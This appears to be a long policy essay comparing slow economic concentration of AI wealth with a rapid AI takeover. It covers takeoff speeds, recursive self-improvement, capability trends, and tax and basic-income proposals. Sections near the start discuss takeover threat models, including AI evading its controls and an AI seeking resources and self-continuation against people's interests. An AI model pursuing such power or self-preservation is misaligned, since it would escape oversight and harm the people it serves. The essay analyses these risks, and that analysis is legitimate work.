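Maria lost control of her truck-parts company over several years, and at any time she could have changed course, or a regulator could have made her. A rapid takeover would not allow that, because one AI system, or the people who control it, would gain a lead over everyone else within days or months and use that lead to seize power. In slow concentration, AI owners gain power over years or decades through ordinary business, as firms automate, profits build up and rich people buy influence.

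### Speed and route to power

Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let one project dominate the world. A project is more likely to gain such a lead if AI improves quickly. A project six months ahead would finish a one-week transition before its rivals started theirs, but in a 20-year transition they would have time to catch up.

According to the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom defines a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes to days, a moderate one as months or years, and a slow one as decades or centuries. Many later writers call a takeoff slow if it takes several years.

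Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, preferred a test based on economic output. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because, before anyone builds very powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly weaker version that would still transform the economy.

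A slow takeoff in this sense could still feel very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. In the model, AI far more capable than people follows within another year.

Growth in total output may also be a late warning sign, as *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out. Suppose AI produces 1% of world output and AI output grows fivefold every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3%. Total output grows by 7% in the first year, 22% in the second and 79% in the third, and it more than triples in the fourth. AI output grows at the same rate throughout, but someone who watched only total output would see little unusual until the second year.

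Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) distinguish two ways AI could gain power in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*. In the first, people rely on AI for more and more work and decisions until they can no longer replace it. In the second, AI suddenly becomes far more numerous or capable. This could happen because enough cheap hardware already exists to run millions of copies, because AI designs faster chips and uses them to design still faster ones, or because it keeps improving its own software. They call a takeoff hard if an AI gains effective control of the world within a few years. Earlier writers had set the limit at months, but Sotala and Yampolskiy thought even a few years might be too short for society to react.

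The speed of a change in power doesn't always indicate whether it will happen through the economy or by force. Hanson reportedly thinks AI could make the economy double in months, but he expects an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution and doubts that it would be a major danger to humanity. Conversely, a company could spend 20 years getting rich by selling military AI and then use that AI to overthrow a government in a weekend.

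### Six differences

| | Slow concentration | Rapid takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains power | AI owners, perhaps only a few of them | One AI system, or the person, company or state that controls it |
| Whether anyone must intend it | No, ordinary saving and competition are enough | A person must intend a human takeover, but an AI could take over without any person wanting it |
| Whether obedient AI prevents it | No | It prevents a takeover by AI, but not by the people it obeys |
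| Warning signs | Labor's falling share of income, concentrated ownership, laws that favor owners | Faster AI research, AI that evades its controls, powerful models that stay inside a company |
| Time to respond | Years or decades | Days to months |
| Whether people can reverse it | Yes at first, through taxes, courts and elections | Probably not, once nobody else has the means to resist |

Much technical research on AI safety is about making AI do what people want. If it succeeded completely, no AI would take power for itself. But a general with obedient drones could still overthrow a government, and the owners of obedient AI-managed firms could grow richer until nobody could check their power. Success would also make the owners more secure, because they would no longer have to worry about losing control of their firms to the AI.

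An AI would not need to hate people to take over. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from more resources and from staying in operation, so one that was indifferent to people might take what they need to live. They add that making some AI systems safe is not enough, because a single unsafe one could still cause this harm.

### Whether a slow process is safer

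Slow concentration gives people more time to correct mistakes than a rapid takeover would. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that in a slow takeoff, developers could work out how AI should behave step by step, without first needing a complete theory of ethics. Courts could hear cases, voters could replace a government, and a country could copy a policy that had worked elsewhere.

A slow takeoff would leave many AI systems competing across the economy. Those with the fewest ethical constraints might outcompete the rest, and the number of systems would make them hard to contain if one became dangerous. People could also grow used to each small loss of influence, as *Gradual Disempowerment* warns.

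Slow concentration is safer than a rapid takeover mainly for societies that act early, because the extra years help only if people can still use them. If a country has a 5% chance each year of passing a reform that would keep AI owners in check, its chance of passing one within 20 years is 64%. If owners' growing influence cuts the yearly chance by a fifth every year, the 20-year chance drops to 22%, and nearly all of that comes from the first decade.

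### The messy middle

In his interview with Imas and Trammell, Patel asked whether a faster takeoff might lead to a fairer distribution of wealth. He was thinking of the "messy middle", a scenario the researcher Molly Kinder has written about, in which AI harms many workers without causing an obvious disaster.

Imas considers gradual job losses one of the worst possibilities because they are less likely to prompt a political response. Governments spent money quickly when COVID arrived, and he thinks a rapid rise in unemployment of just two or three percentage points would count as a national emergency. In the United States, two points is more than three million people. If they all lost their jobs within six months, over 500,000 would do so each month. Over 20 years, it would be about 14,000 a month, and the unemployment rate might barely move if most of them found other work.

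This is roughly what happened to the telephone operators who moved into worse-paid work between 1920 and 1940. The technology to replace them already existed, but companies took two decades to adopt it everywhere. Imas cites a study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* that found most of these operators also ended up underemployed. The study covers only one occupation, but it shows how automation can make workers poorer without leaving many of them unemployed.

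Helping such workers is also politically awkward. The government doesn't know exactly who lost a job because of AI. Patel gives the example of a Meta employee who earned $200,000 a year and is among the first to be laid off. Few voters who earn much less would want to pay her $200,000 a year to stay at home. An equal payment to everyone would avoid that problem, but the savings from a few layoffs would give each person very little if divided among the whole country.

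Trammell thinks there is only a narrow range of conditions in which AI would displace many people without creating enough wealth to compensate them. Suppose AI replaces a million workers who each cost $100,000 a year. If the AI costs $95,000 per worker, mostly for chips and electricity, the saving is $5 billion, or $5,000 for each person who lost a job. If it costs $10,000 per worker, the saving is $90 billion, enough to pay each of them $90,000. Trammell expects AI that can replace so many people to make the economy grow very fast. Patel adds that a system able to do everything a software engineer does could probably do many other office jobs, so automation would soon spread to other professions.

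This is a good answer to the worry that there would be too little money, but it doesn't show that anyone would share the money. As Imas says, his and Trammell's models contain no politics. A country could grow rich enough to compensate every displaced worker and still not do so, because compensation never seemed urgent in any given month. However, the 2026 midterms suggest that people can turn against AI without mass unemployment, since most voters already expected it to do more harm than good.

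### How a commercial lead could become decisive

Slow concentration could also lead to a rapid takeover. Suppose a company earns more than its rivals because it has the best model. It spends the money on computing power to run more copies of the model as AI researchers. These copies help build the next model sooner, and that model does even more of the research. Rodriguez describes this loop, known as recursive self-improvement (RSI), in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* and notes that each round leaves people less time to check that the new model is safe.

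If the first new model takes 12 months to build and each model cuts the time needed for the next by 30%, the first four take about 30 months and the next four take just over seven months. But improvements may become harder to find. If each model needed 43% more work than the last, the two effects would cancel out and every model would take 12 months. The danger depends largely on which effect is stronger.

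The loop could seem harmless for a long time. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that the parts of research that still need people limit how fast the whole project can go. Suppose a project needs 100 days of human work, and AI does its part almost instantly. The project goes twice as fast once AI takes over half of the human work, and a hundred times as fast once only one day of human work is left, so most of the acceleration comes at the very end.

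Faster research also makes the same lead more valuable. If everyone's research speeds up tenfold, a six-month lead is worth five years of progress at the old pace. The leader might then stop selling its best model, because it would earn more by using the model for research. Rivals could no longer copy the model by training on its outputs, and outsiders might not know how capable it was.

Better software would not give the company an army or factories, and a government could still cut off its electricity. But Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR expects that AI produced by such a loop could quickly invent new weapons and easily defeat humanity in a conflict, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). A government would have to act before then, perhaps while the company still looked like any other successful business.

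### How fast AI is improving

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete half of the time, where length is the number of hours a skilled human would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks, which is about tenfold growth a year. Public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, or about sevenfold growth a year.

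The trend in time horizons is more certain than their lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

Progress on tasks that require judgment is harder to see. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use the results for training.

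AI also does worse on real work inside AI companies. In October, agents at OpenAI completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. That is rapid improvement, but still far from completing half of 27-hour tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Part of the gap may arise because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert in the particular field might work up to ten times faster.

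The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and estimated that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as three. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found no clear obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months.

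Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Naam cites an analysis by Imas and the economist Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic's employees reported being about 12 times as productive with its best internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If the whole company is improving its models only twice as fast, either those employees are overestimating their productivity or something other than their work is limiting the company's progress.

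Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. According to Decrypt, the lab's internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and the lab credited an unusually good result for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. He may have meant newer models than the October report covered. The October report is the better evidence until Google DeepMind publishes measurements for those models.

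Christiano, who proposed the 2018 test and now sits on OpenAI's board, has become far more worried. Speaking for himself in November 2026, he said there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones notes that this is an extreme view even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom expect such dangers in a few years. If he is right, a takeover could come long before world output had doubled over four years, so people who waited for that signal would act too late.

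### Responses to each danger

Taxes, wider ownership and competition rules are suited to countering slow concentration, because they change who receives income and who controls companies over many years. They are too slow to stop a rapid takeover. If an AI seized power in three months, a tax that a legislature debated for one year and collected the next would come too late.

Limits on AI development would work better against a rapid takeover than against slow concentration. Governments could cap the computing power companies use for training, require people to stay in charge of AI research, or pause work on the most advanced models. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano wants a pause until developers are much better at making AI safe and secure. Such limits would do little about slow concentration, because firms could spend years automating work with existing models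 even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. A pause might even protect today's leading companies from new rivals.

Voluntary limits have some support. Amodei called on September 12 for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the idea, The Indian Express reports, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. Any company that slows down alone risks losing its lead, so a binding rule would be more reliable. It would also have to start soon enough, but most measures in the SAFE AI Act draft would take effect only after 18 months, longer than the 6 to 12 months in which Christiano thinks AI could take over.

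A government might therefore need emergency powers to halt a training run or shut down a data center within hours. But if those powers also let a president seize the most capable AI, the president might declare an emergency to get it. A law could reduce this risk by allowing officials to switch systems off but not to use them, and by ending each order after a few weeks unless the legislature renewed it.

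Better information would help against both dangers. OpenAI says the law should require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is accelerating its own development. Evaluators such as METR depend on companies for access. A law could require companies to show a regulator the evidence they hide from competitors, including how capable their unreleased models are and how much of their research is done by AI.

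## Taxes and cash transfers

Taxes and cash transfers work too slowly to stop a sudden takeover, but over decades they could give people who own no AI a large part of the income from it. If labor's share of income fell, governments would also have to replace much of their existing revenue, just as more people needed help. According to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), payroll taxes bring in about 36% of American federal revenue and the individual income tax another 49%, and only about a fifth of the income tax comes from business and investment. Roughly three quarters of federal revenue therefore comes from labor.

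### Three scenarios for where the income goes

Growiec and colleagues judge each proposed tax by its effect in three scenarios: AI remains a tool that people use, it does some essential tasks alone, or it does all of them. Workers keep a large share of income in the first two, but in the third nearly all of it goes to the owners of computers, robots and other physical capital.

The share of income that goes to AI software eventually falls toward zero in all three scenarios. Software is easy to copy, so it becomes plentiful, and income goes to whatever remains scarce, which is human work in the first two scenarios and hardware in the third.

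Suppose hardware receives a third of income, and the elasticity of substitution between hardware and cognitive work is 0.5. If AI makes cognitive work a hundred times as plentiful while hardware grows only tenfold, hardware's share rises to 83%. Growiec and colleagues conclude that once AI can do everything, only policies that reach hardware capital will permanently reduce inequality. Before then, the owners of AI software may make very large profits.

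This conclusion assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes to output, so a company that kept collecting AI rent on its model would be an exception. For now, though, Nvidia's large profits and AI developers' losses fit the prediction that the income will go to hardware.

Taxes also change behavior, because people do less of what a tax makes expensive and look for ways around it:

| Tax on | Who pays | What it discourages | How people avoid it |
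|---|---|---|---|
| Capital income | Companies, shareholders and landlords | Saving and investment | Shifting profits abroad, or never selling shares that have gained value |
| Wealth | Rich people | Saving | Undervaluing private companies, or moving away |
| Inheritances | Estates or heirs | Saving for heirs | Trusts and early gifts |
| Consumption | Anyone who buys things | Spending | Having a company pay for personal expenses |
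| Land | Landowners | Very little | Claiming that the value is in the buildings |
| Robots | Businesses that use them | Automation | Calling the machine something else |
| Computing power | Data center owners, and their customers through higher prices | Building data centers | Using computers abroad |
| Tokens | AI companies, and their customers through higher prices | Using AI | Redefining tokens, or running a model privately |

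### Capital income and wealth

Trammell and Patel would tax capital at rates that rise steeply with wealth, because a flat rate would not stop large fortunes from outgrowing small ones. Suppose a wealthy owner earns 9% a year, everyone else earns 7%, and they all reinvest their after-tax returns. Without a tax, the owner's fortune doubles relative to other people's every 37 years. If everyone pays 25% of their capital income, it still doubles every 49 years. To stop the relative gap from widening, the owner would have to pay about 42% while everyone else paid 25%.

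Such a tax would discourage saving, and Trammell and Patel expect this to do more harm after full automation than it does today. Growth now comes mainly from technology that saves labor. In an automated economy it would come from building more machines, so lower saving would mean permanently slower growth. If capital earns 10% a year and owners reinvest everything, output grows 6.7-fold in 20 years. If the government takes half of that income and gives it to people who spend it all, output grows only 2.7-fold. People without capital would still be better off than if they received nothing.

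Trammell and Patel would accept the slower growth to keep ownership, and the power that comes with it, widely spread. They note that if a society only wanted equal incomes, the state could own all the capital and pay everyone the same amount.

Mowshowitz doubts that the damage would be small just because robots don't need high pay. He argues that the robots might work as hard as before, but whoever directs them would choose different goals. An owner who could keep only a tenth of a factory's profit might have her robots build her a palace instead.

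American companies already legally avoid much of the tax on their profits. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. The federal rate is 21%, but Alphabet paid 7.9%, Meta 3.6%, Microsoft 2.4% and Amazon 1.4%. One reason is that a company can deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately. If it buys $10 billion of chips that last five years, it can deduct all $10 billion in the first year instead of $2 billion a year. It then owes more tax later, but it can keep postponing the bill by buying more chips.

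Korinek and Lockwood suggest a profit tax that exempts the ordinary return on an investment. If investors put $100 billion into an AI company and need 8% a year, the first $8 billion of annual profit would be untaxed. A 50% tax on a profit of $20 billion would raise $6 billion. The investment would remain worthwhile because investors would earn more than they needed. This is a good way to tax AI rent, but it would raise little if competition removed the rent, even if capital received 90% of national income.

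A wealth tax applies to what people own, whether or not it earned anything that year, so how heavy a given rate is depends on the return. A 2% tax takes 40% of the income from wealth that earns 5% a year, but only 5% of the income from wealth that earns 40%. In a fast-growing economy, a rate that sounds drastic today might barely slow the growth of the largest fortunes.

Under a wealth tax, the founder of an unlisted startup might owe millions on shares that she can't easily sell. Mowshowitz thinks that most rich people put up with high income taxes in a place they value, but that wealth taxes make them leave with their capital. He is much less worried about whether a major power could enforce a wealth tax in an automated economy. But he doubts that whoever held power would want to enforce one if voters no longer had economic or military strength.

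### Inheritances and minimum spending

Trammell and Patel think an inheritance tax would discourage saving less than taxing people while they are alive, because people tend to care less about their heirs' money than about their own. They cite research finding that about half of what people leave behind is money they had meant to spend before they died. They would tax large inheritances and add to small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby.

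Mowshowitz objects that people in such an advanced society may not die of old age, so there might be few inheritances to tax. The tax would also be weaker if people still died but lived much longer. A family that pays 40% of its fortune once every 30 years faces the equivalent of a 1.7% annual wealth tax. If it pays once every 150 years, the equivalent is 0.3%. Mowshowitz also argues that a tax high enough to raise much revenue at death would badly distort people's behavior.

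Trammell and Patel also suggest making rich people spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations already must. If the state confiscated any required amount they failed to spend, the rule would work like a 100% tax on saving above a limit. Poorer people, they add, might need a maximum on their spending, because they could otherwise use up assets that they and their descendants would need forever.

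Mowshowitz expects the spending minimum to cause enormous waste, and he asks what would count as spending. Trammell and Patel concede that owners might "spend" on things close to investment, such as research. Campaign donations are also spending, so a rule meant to limit the power of the rich could push more of their money into politics.

### Consumption

Korinek and Lockwood propose relying mainly on consumption taxes while AI gradually displaces workers. A tax on what people buy leaves companies free to invest in AI, and it still raises money when buyers live on dividends instead of wages. Most rich countries already tax consumption through a value-added tax, but the US federal government does not.

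In a simple model of full automation, Trammell and Patel find that a flat consumption tax causes no economic distortion if the revenue is divided equally among everyone. It doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. But it doesn't stop ownership from concentrating. Suppose the rate is 20%, and an owner with $10 billion earns $700 million a year and buys $10 million of goods. She pays $2 million in tax, or 0.3% of her income, and can reinvest the other $688 million. A family that earns $60,000 and spends it all buys $50,000 of goods and pays $10,000 in tax, or 17% of its income. The family may get back more than $10,000, but the owner's share of capital keeps growing.

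A government could tax the difference between people's income and their savings, with higher rates for people who spend more. Trammell and Patel warn that rich people might then save their money until a later government cut the rates.

Consumption taxes would also raise little revenue if AI systems ran companies by themselves and reinvested nearly everything, since there would be little human consumption to tax. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing the resources those systems accumulate. Mowshowitz worries that a tax on human spending would speed up people's loss of influence, because only people, not AI systems, would pay it.

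### Land and energy

Land can't leave the country, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. But a land tax can't raise more than the land earns. If an acre brings its owner $1,000 a year, nobody will want to own it if the tax is higher. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources receive no more than about 5% of income. If output is $90,000 per person, taxing away that entire share would raise $4,500 per person.

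A tax on city land could raise more for now, because people pay a lot to be near other people. The share of natural resources could also rise in the very long run, as robot factories and solar panels fill the available space. Mowshowitz strongly favors taxing natural resources to raise revenue, but doesn't expect this to reduce inequality much.

Electricity is easy to tax because utilities already measure it. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Andrea Salinas, a Democratic member of Congress, has proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on large data centers. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which is only about $5 per American. More efficient chips would reduce both a data center's electricity bill and its tax.

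### Robots and computing power

Supporters of robot taxes argue that the tax system encourages companies to replace people. An American company can deduct both a $100,000 salary and a $100,000 machine from its taxable profit, but it owes $7,650 in payroll tax on the salary. According to OnLabor, a labor law blog, Bill Gates wants to tax robots and AI use to remove this incentive.

The scope of such a tax is hard to define. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks what counts as one robot. A warehouse might have 50 robot arms that share one control system, and its owner would have an incentive to report them as a single robot. Computing power is easier to define, since regulators could count chips.

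Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxing computing power or robots for now, comparing it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They would instead tax robot services sold to consumers, such as deliveries. Growiec and colleagues, by contrast, find that taxes on computing power and robots could lastingly reduce income inequality, because they expect the income to go to the owners of these machines.

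Much of this disagreement is about timing. Korinek and Lockwood focus mainly on the years when cheap AI still depends on rapid investment, while Growiec and colleagues look further ahead. Waiting to tax AI owners makes economic sense but is politically risky, because they may be much harder to tax once they are richer. A law could set a low rate now and raise it automatically as capital's share of income grows.

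Senate Democrats have proposed changes that would affect data centers sooner. Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026) would fund help for displaced workers with money tied to AI infrastructure "rather than taxing artificial intelligence usage or innovation directly". Leddy reports that Warner and Ron Wyden both want to stop data centers from deducting the full cost of equipment all at once. Wyden would also tax data center operators' total receipts. The Tax Foundation, a research group, argues that the government should treat all investments alike and tax the profits that result. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute would end subsidies for data centers, which he thinks companies would build anyway.

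Growiec and colleagues also discuss a plan by Larsen and others in which governments would limit the total production of robots and computing hardware, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. This would work much like a tax on capital but be harder to avoid, because a company would have to buy the permit before it built anything. Unlike an ordinary income tax, the limit could also slow a dangerous race to build more powerful AI.

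### Tokens and AI revenue

*Position* (2026), by Irwin, Wu and Barez, proposes a tax on tokens. A token is the unit of text, often a word or part of a word, by which companies bill for AI. At a 10% rate, an AI company would owe 10 cents for every dollar of tokens it sold. Each country would tax the AI that people used there, even if the model ran elsewhere, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue.

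In August 2026 Greg Casar and two other Democrats in the House of Representatives introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a statement from his office, says that large AI companies would pay tax on the value of the tokens they sell or on their AI revenue, whichever is higher. The money would fund new jobs in fields such as housing, infrastructure and child care. The tax rate would rise with unemployment. PRIA's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, gives starting rates of 2% for tokens and 3% for revenue.

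The tax would raise little at those rates. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion a year at that pace. Three percent of that is about $3.2 billion, or roughly $10 per American. Casar intends the tax to grow if AI causes mass unemployment, but the rate might stay low if displaced workers took worse jobs instead of becoming unemployed.

AI companies also decide how to count tokens. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues point out in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) that a company can report the word "Damascus" as two tokens or four, and the customer can't check which the model used. A company that charges by the token earns more by reporting more tokens. If it owed a fixed tax on each token, it could pay less by switching to longer tokens. The count also depends on the language, so people could pay different amounts of tax for the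 same sentence in different languages.

Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to check the token count, but this would be a weak safeguard at a company such as Google, which runs its own models on its own computers. Casar's bill deals with the problem more simply, by charging either the token tax or a tax on revenue, whichever is higher. In a New York Times interview quoted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, he says this rule is meant to stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token. At the starting rates, the tax on revenue is higher unless the tokens are worth more than one and a half times what the company charged for them. The token tax would therefore matter mainly when a company gave its AI away or sold it to a partner at an artificially low price.

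Falling prices are a bigger problem for a fixed tax. The investor Mark Cuban has suggested a levy of less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to CryptoNewz's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax*. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, says that token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year for two years. If a million tokens cost $10, a levy of 40 cents adds 4% to the price. After a 200-fold fall, they would cost 5 cents, and the levy would be eight times the price. A percentage tax would stay in proportion to the price, but it would raise the same revenue after such a fall only if people used 200 times as many tokens.

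Economists usually prefer not to tax what businesses buy from one another, because the tax can build up at every stage of production. Irwin and colleagues would therefore tax only AI that consumers use, as would Korinek and Lockwood. This would exempt most of the industry's sales. Large customers alone, mostly organizations, provide about three quarters of Anthropic's revenue. Casar would tax sales to businesses too, because he wants to make replacing workers more expensive. A business could avoid buying tokens by downloading an open-weight model and running it itself. Under his bill, it would still owe the tax if it used the model to cut its workforce costs, but it might be difficult to prove that the business had used the model this way.

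Growiec and colleagues expect token taxes to reduce long-run inequality less than the other proposals. Such a tax could help at first, because few people own AI software, but its effect would fade as software's share of income fell. However, their model treats the price of AI as income from software alone, while more than half of Anthropic's revenue pays for computing. A tax on AI sales would therefore reach some hardware income and might remain useful for longer than they predict.

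### A basic income paid from capital

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone. Suppose a country produces $90,000 per person a year, taxes capital income at 25% and divides the proceeds equally. If 40% of income goes to capital, or $36,000 per person, everyone gets $9,000 a year. If capital's share rises to 80%, the payment doubles to $18,000, even with the same output and tax rate.

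But average labor income falls from $54,000 to $18,000 per person. Including the basic income, someone with average earnings and no capital would have $63,000 before the change and $36,000 after it. Output would have to grow by 75% for that person to be as well off as before. Rapid growth from AI could achieve this within a few years, and the government could also raise the tax rate.

The government would also have to pay for schools, courts and pensions. Suppose it now collects $16,000 per person, of which $12,000 comes from labor. If labor income fell by two thirds and tax rates stayed the same, labor taxes would bring in $4,000. Filling the $8,000 gap would use almost half of the $18,000.

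The payment also has to grow with the economy. If output grew by 10% a year, a payment fixed at $9,000 would fall from 10% of output per person to 1.5% after 20 years. Growiec and colleagues suggest linking the payment to output or total capital. They expect owners to lobby for a payment that grows more slowly than their own income.

Growiec and colleagues report that basic income pilots have generally improved people's well-being and had little effect on how much they work. No country has permanently adopted a basic income. The pilots are weak evidence about a national program because they don't show how owners would react to the taxes that paid for it.

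Bond and Kremens found that a basic income would raise workers' consumption faster than slowing automation would. Some politicians still object to it. Casar calls a small basic income for everyone "dystopic" and says that Americans want to contribute through work. His jobs program would be better suited to a country where people can still do useful work than to one where AI does everything.

New York lawmaker Alex Bores proposed payments that would begin only when AI had displaced a meaningful amount of human work (Wang, 2026, *NY Lawmaker Proposes AI Dividend Tax to Fund Direct Payments to Americans*). This would save money if AI turned out to be less disruptive than he fears. But officials would have to decide when the condition was met, and slow job losses might never seem serious enough. A payment that rose automatically with capital's share of income would not require that decision.

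### What a payment does not change

A basic income changes what people can buy, but not who owns the capital. Growiec and colleagues consider an extreme case where the government takes all capital income and divides it equally. Everyone in their fully automated economy would have the same income, yet a small group could still own every robot and data center. Those owners would have no more income to spend on politics than anyone else, but they could still decide what the machines built and whom they served. Universal basic capital would instead give everyone a share of the capital itself.

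People who lived on the payment would also depend on whoever could stop it. An employee who quarrels with her boss can look for another job, but a basic income has only one payer. A government could threaten to suspend the payments of people who joined a protest, or let inflation reduce the value of everyone's payments. Mowshowitz argues that once people have no leverage, any money they receive is charity, whether it comes from the state or from rich individuals.

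Voters have leverage while elections work, and they have used it to protect pensions for decades. A law could make cash transfers continue unless the legislature voted to stop them, and could let people sue if a payment didn't arrive. But these protections would work only if the government obeyed the courts and still had to win elections.

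## Countries that own AI and countries that import it

A government can share the income from AI only if it can tax that income, and most countries have no leading AI company to tax. The United States could tax Anthropic and OpenAI at home. Britain or Nigeria would mostly have to tax foreign companies, which have owners abroad and may report their profits in another country. If AI replaced their workers, these countries could lose wages without gaining much from the profits.

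### Cheap labor and imported machines

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel explain that poor countries had plenty of workers but used them inefficiently. A tailor who makes one shirt a day with a needle might make ten with an imported sewing machine. Rich countries already have the machines, so they need new inventions to keep growing.

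*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) describes how East Asia built a development strategy on cheap labor. Half a century ago, advisers told South Korea to concentrate on growing rice, but it chose industry. Workers made simple goods for export, the exports paid for machinery, and companies learned enough to move on to more complex products.

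Korinek and Stiglitz expect this strategy to weaken as machines replace cheap labor. If a robot can sew a shirt for less than the lowest-paid worker, a clothing company may as well build its factory near its customers. The new methods would also be harder to learn, because private companies keep much of the knowledge and data behind AI to themselves.

Their model shows how a whole country could become poorer while the world becomes richer. World output is

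*Y* = *K*^α × *L*^(1 − α)

Suppose the world has 2 units of capital and 1 unit of labor, and new machines raise capital's share of income from one third to one half. World output rises by 12%, but the wage falls by 16%. A country that owns no capital and lives by exporting what its workers make becomes 16% poorer. If the world had 10 units of capital, the same machines would raise the wage by 10%, because output would grow enough to more than make up for labor's smaller share.

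When winners and losers live in the same country, its government can tax one group to compensate the other, but no government can do this for the whole world. Wages may recover as owners build more machines, but Korinek and Stiglitz show that owners of land or natural resources could take the gains instead. A crowded country that exports shirts to pay for imported food might then struggle to feed its people.

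AI would also help poor countries in some ways. It could advise farmers on their particular soil and weather, for example. Imas told Patel that mobile banking is much more common in Nigeria than in Germany, and that AI might similarly let poor countries skip a stage of development. These benefits could greatly improve people's lives without closing the gap with rich countries. Under full automation, Trammell and Patel expect countries' relative incomes per person to stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with.

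### Natural resources as a substitute

A country whose labor has lost its value could still sell oil, metals or energy. American companies are already building data centers in the Gulf states because of their oil. But natural resources account for only about 5% of world income. If all of that income went to the poorer half of humanity, each person would get about $1,300 a year.

Poor countries don't own all of their natural resources. Trammell and Patel note that foreigners own about half of South Africa's. AI may also help companies use less fuel and material, which would be good for the climate but bad for countries that depend on oil exports. Korinek and Stiglitz expect exporters of rare earth metals to fare very differently from oil exporters.

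### A simulation of both kinds of country

Wossnig used his simulation of an automated economy to compare a country that owns AI with one that imports it. The simulation has 2,000 households, one firm that stands for all companies, a government and the rest of the world. It runs for 600 periods, and every payment by one party is income for another, so money can't appear or vanish.

In the firm, robots work alongside routine workers, and AI works alongside cognitive workers. Machines do half of the tasks in each group at the start, and about 95% of the routine tasks and 99% of the cognitive ones by the end. The elasticity of substitution is 0.6 between machines and people, which makes them gross complements, and 1.2 between the two groups. Robots lose 5% of their value each year and AI hardware loses 18%.

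Wealth becomes unequal because some households keep earning higher returns than others. Wossnig took the spread of returns from research on real households. Without taxes, the richest 1% then hold about 24% of all wealth, which is realistic for a rich country.

Wossnig first tested taxes in a simpler version of his model, with one kind of automation and no AI rent. A 2% wealth tax cut the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to 0.15, while an income tax that paid for a basic income lowered it only to 0.58. He calls the wealth tax's effect an upper bound. The government takes part of the tax in shares at their book value, so nobody has to sell shares at a low price to pay it. Over time the government comes to own more than half of all shares. Wealth is more equal among households partly because so much of it belongs to the state.

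The full version of the simulation adds AI rent of about 13% of output. If the AI's owners live in the country, the Gini coefficient is about 0.60, and even a 5% wealth tax lowers it only to 0.54. The 0.15 result is therefore a poor guide to how well a wealth tax would work on AI fortunes. The simulation also divides the rent among all shareholders in proportion to their holdings, so it leaves out founders who own a large part of one AI company.

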